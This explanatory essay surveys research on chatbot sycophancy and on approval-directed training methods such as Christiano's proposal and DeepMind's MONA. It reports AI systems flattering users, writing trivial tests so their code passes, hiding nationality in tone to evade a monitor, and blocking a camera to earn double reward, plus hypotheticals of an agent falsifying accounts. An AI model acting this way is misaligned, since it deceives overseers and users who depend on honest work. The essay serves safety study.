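
*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Of these, 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot set up to take the user's side or a less sycophantic version. Compared with the second group, those whose chatbot took their side were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality.

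People still choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to three chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

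In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a limit to this preference. They used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and randomly assigned about 400 people to them. Half the participants discussed political questions, and the other half got feedback on emails they had written. The researchers also measured how often each version gave accurate answers when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong one.

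| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to agree even against the facts | 8.7% |

Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

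The results of the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do, so in effect they too compared ordinary behaviour with something stricter. Both studies suggest that users penalise a chatbot for being less agreeable than they are used to, but there is less evidence that they reward one for being more agreeable. Training on approval might therefore make sycophancy hard to reduce but not increase it indefinitely, although an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic enough that OpenAI withdrew the update.

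### Proposed safeguards

Developers who ignored users' reactions altogether would lose useful information. OpenAI still considers the thumbs data often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o.

One safeguard is to give approval a small weight. Meta's model with a weight of 0.1 got about a third of the extra hearts, with a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the researchers didn't see it repeat its goodbyes. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores highly for helpfulness. This should prevent a cheerful "bye" in reply to gibberish, but it would do less to prevent flattery if paid evaluators also find flattering answers helpful.

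Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings the rate back to 10%. They prove that the right penalty keeps the trained model no more sycophantic than the original while changing it as little as possible. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that recognises such agreement. But agreement can be implicit, as when an answer leaves out evidence against the user's belief, and training could favour whatever forms the program misses.

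Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead recommend checking how often people reward agreement with true and false claims, and then rebalancing the examples before training. They also suggest leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for a factual correction.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests look good.

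In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues likewise suggest training on users' trust, or on whether they keep using the chatbot. But Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it, so these measures could reward the same behaviour as a thumbs up.

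A better measure would have to capture what people think of advice after acting on it. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent personal messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". If they had given the draft a thumbs up when it appeared, that rating would have counted in the draft's favour.

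## Approving each action instead of the outcome

People can judge advice better after acting on it. But a system trained on those later judgements gains from anything that improves them, including steps that hide a bad result. Three years before he and his colleagues published the backflip experiment, Paul Christiano proposed an alternative in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He imagined an overseer called Hugh and an agent that always takes

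the action Hugh would be expected to rate highest, if he considered it at length

This resembles TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted rating. But Hugh doesn't normally rate anything, and the agent instead predicts the rating he would give if he understood the situation and had, for example, a few hours to think.

Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and discovers that it has paid a bill twice. It can report the mistake or alter the records so that nobody notices. If its reward is Hugh's approval at the end of the month, altering the records may earn a higher reward, because Hugh will see tidy accounts. An approval-directed agent instead predicts how Hugh would rate altering the records if he knew what the agent was doing. He would rate it badly, and the agent doesn't consider how satisfied he would be at the end of the month. For the same reason, the agent gains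 nothing by making Hugh easier to please next month.

The separation is less complete if Hugh rates each action after the agent takes it and the agent learns to predict those ratings. Christiano said that such an agent would not try to manipulate the ratings, but acknowledged that its predictions depend on its own behaviour, which affects what Hugh does later. An action that would change Hugh's opinion of it could therefore still get a high predicted rating.

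For simple decisions, the method needs little new technology. Christiano had written a program that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two ways of carrying out the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the option he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have followed the model's confident predictions and left the remaining choices to him.

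### How such an agent would fail

Much of Christiano's case is that mistakes are less dangerous when an agent is guided by approval of each action than when it pursues a goal. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would only glance at each action. The agent would then do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he had also approved of actions that hid the problem. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the mistake and oppose anyone who tries to correct it.

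Christiano also expected that people could improve the overseer and the agent together. An overseer who judges outcomes may have to evaluate consequences far into the future, but one who judges a simple agent's actions only has to evaluate simple actions. As the agent improves, it can advise Hugh on his ratings or oversee its own successor. This only works if each overseer approves of handing over to a stronger one and can recognise a real improvement.

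The argument about mild failures is more convincing when the overseer is careless than when he is biased. If Hugh enjoys flattery and would still enjoy it after hours of thought, the agent will flatter him, and he may not see this as a mistake. The ratings that rewarded flattery from GPT-4o were quick reactions, so they don't show how people would have judged the same answers after long reflection.

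### The weaker of the two

Christiano himself stated the main drawback. The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. In his chess example, a program should make good moves rather than moves Hugh thinks are good. Suppose the program can calculate that sacrificing its queen wins the game twelve moves later, but Hugh would see only the lost queen, however long he studied the board. An approval-directed program would keep the queen, while one trained to win could learn to sacrifice it.

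But Hugh's judgement can be better than his own play. The rating is hypothetical, so the agent can predict what rating he would give if he had far more time than he could really spare, powerful computers and many assistants. He could also judge smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should examine next. Christiano argued that a program making billions of choices a second, each as good as Hugh could make with careful thought, might become much smarter than Hugh. The argument depends on good small decisions adding up to good large ones.

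### A bridge that may collapse

The scale Hugh uses also affects what the agent does. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other. The expected ratings are

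crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

so the agent drives across. It has correctly chosen the action most likely to be best, but the ratings contain no information about how bad a collapse would be. A thumbs up or a choice between two actions has the same defect.

One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. With invented values of 1 for a safe crossing, −1000 for a collapse and 0.9 for the detour, crossing is worth

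0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) ≈ −9

and the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if the chance of a collapse were below about 1 in 10,000.

The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what the agent knew. He would rate crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe, and would give a lucky crossing a low rating. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if he understands what possibilities the agent is considering.

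### MONA: credit for one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

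immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer can approve a step because they expect it to be useful later, but must do so without seeing the outcome. The agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer understands how each step helps.

Approving each action is meant to prevent reward hacking that requires several steps. In the first experiment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote a program. It earned reward for correct test cases, even if they covered the problem poorly, and then for the share of them that its program passed.

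Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 1 for correctness, but the program passes only 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, the trivial tests earn a total reward of 2 and the thorough ones 1.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. Under MONA, both choices score 1 at the first step, and the program's later success doesn't affect either score.

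The results fit this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods, so the difference came from how far back each method credited earlier actions for a reward.

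In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second language model penalised any hint of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model's decisions became almost perfect, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same income as leaving very little to spare. With MONA, accuracy stayed close to 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

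In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, so it had not learned to do so from the monitor's penalty. The researchers suspect the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality in a loan decision.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then get rewarded for pushing in both. With ordinary training, it learned to do this. With MONA and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box. With less accurate approval, the agent needed credit from a few later steps to perform well, and at some settings it could perform well without blocking the camera.

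### What short-sighted training gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. This was an advantage in the first two tests because the extra reward came from cheating. But the researchers built a loophole into all three tests, so the tests don't measure how much reward the agent loses on tasks where the reward is right.

Go is such a task, because a win counts however it is achieved. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now called Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. For the systems of 2025, they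 preferred better monitoring instead.

The tests also used overseers that were easier to obtain than a reliable judge of real work would be. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the accurate approval in the grid task with a learned version. Two simple models predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the difference between their predictions was the reward.

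| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released. The last row comes from a single run of about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe, and longer training could produce either better work or more cheating.

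### Cheating within a step

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later deception, but an action still earns extra reward if it looks better to the overseer than it is. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step, and it went unrewarded only because the researchers had also penalised long programs. Sycophancy also works within a single answer, so Farquhar and colleagues don't expect MONA to prevent it.

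Christiano foresaw that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he didn't understand, and that an agent looking for the highest rating might find them. He proposed applying approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. Hugh would disapprove of a search for his mistakes, so the agent wouldn't carry one out. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on the debate, IssaRice quotes a sceptic who doubts that this changes much, because the agent still has to choose somehow, and the same problems may return unless someone specifies a procedure other than picking the highest score. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals inside it.

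In a discussion of the post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), one reader asked whether an agent that controls a computer would learn actions that impress its overseers but accomplish nothing. Another participant answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu", but would then see the menu and approve of going back. The agent would waste some clicks but still book the table.

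That answer works for errors that the next screen reveals. For subtler ones, a third participant proposed having models debate each step before a person judges it. The person would mark down any leap she couldn't follow, even a correct one, if she could have followed a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion. This would make the agent easier to oversee but slower.

All these proposals assume that single actions are easier to judge than long sequences. A single action leaves less room to hide a trick, but people still disagree about how to judge it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also warns that reviewers who get too many requests start approving them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)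 says people cannot approve every action of an agent working on long tasks. Both concern agents already in use, but training involves even more actions, so a model would have to predict people's approval for most of them.

The size of a step is a compromise, because the overseer must approve a great many steps if each is a single click, but the agent can cheat within a step that covers a week's work.

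### Overseers who judge by results

Most people judge actions partly by hindsight. A manager comes to trust a sales technique because it has worked before, and Christiano listed hindsight among the extra resources Hugh could use. MONA is stricter, since approval must not depend on what the agent's action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without this rule. In the loan task, they rated each rewritten application by whether an unchanging copy of the model then made the right decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this helped the copy decide correctly. The first step earned no credit from the agent's later decisions, but the approval itself now rewarded the hack.

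An overseer can let outcomes influence her approval without meaning to. Suppose she asks traders in a prediction market how well each rewritten application will turn out. They may notice that a gloomy tone is associated with rejected applicants and bet accordingly, without mentioning the reason. She would then approve of the hack without recognising it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Having the overseer predict an action's usefulness herself is among the safest. At the other extreme, she watches the whole task and passes the final reward back to each step, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

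### Competing with training on outcomes

Developers of language-model agents already reward individual steps, but often in ways that MONA rules out. *PAIR* (2026) describes a natural approach in which the agent finishes the task and the training algorithm then passes the final reward back to earlier steps. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's final checks after each turn and credits that turn for any progress. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer applications, agents trained with this method completed more tasks than those trained with the alternatives at all three model sizes tested. The advantage came from crediting the turn that made the progress, which supports judging actions separately, though a program measured that progress by inspecting the result of each turn.

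*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a reason to tie approval to results. An agent that earns a point for each field it fills in on a web form may fill in fields repeatedly and never submit the form. The guide recommends rewarding intermediate steps only when they serve the real goal. An overseer who understood the task could also refuse to approve pointless typing, but having a program check whether the form was submitted takes much less effort.

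Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks both whether a developer can train a system with a given method without losing its lead, and whether the resulting system can do the work people want. Approving each action does worse on the first question if it needs expensive judges, and on the second if good strategies look bad to the judges. Neither *ProCredit* nor MONA's tests compared judging actions with judging outcomes on the same realistic task, so how much worse is unknown. A developer might accept the disadvantage where a mistake would be disastrous and results are easy to fake.

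### The 2026 debate

Christiano later developed iterated amplification, a way to strengthen the overseer. In the version Hubinger describes, a person answers questions with help from a model, and the model then trains to imitate their joint answers. The person works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The overseer's ability can keep growing if people can always split a hard question into easier ones, but it will stop growing if some questions need an insight that splitting them doesn't provide.

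Steven Byrnes wants to keep the approval-directed agent but rejects this method, arguing in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) that no version of amplification would work very well. He starts from the researcher Abram Demski's distinction between seeking the approval of Hugh as he is now and of Hugh as he will be later. A plan to brainwash Hugh scores well if the later Hugh judges it, because he will have been brainwashed into approving, but badly if the present Hugh does.

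Demski raised two difficulties. An agent may consider billions of plans, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to judge them, and it may be wrong where the real Hugh would be right. Hugh may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan. If the agent proposes an experiment in a branch of physics it has just invented, neither he nor an imitation of him can tell whether the experiment makes sense.

Byrnes argues that human pride already works in a similar way, though he doesn't claim to solve either problem. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, but while considering the trick he imagines Hugh disapproving of it, which makes him less likely to go through with it. Byrnes thinks this shows that a capable mind can choose its actions partly by imagined approval. He concedes that other motives can outweigh it, and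 that he doesn't know whether the example leads to a safe design for AI.

One commenter objected that imagined approval has nothing to correct it. If Alex is wrong about what Hugh values, or Hugh is wrong about what is good, Alex can go on feeling proud of the wrong things. Asking the real Hugh from time to time would help with the first error but not the second.

Another commenter suggested a partial solution to Hugh's ignorance. An agent must have built its new physics from simpler ideas, so developers could reward it for explaining the plan until the imitation of Hugh understood it. Hugh could then approve of some plans he would never have thought of. He would still have to reject a sound plan if he couldn't follow the explanation, and the agent would have a reason to make a bad plan easy to believe.
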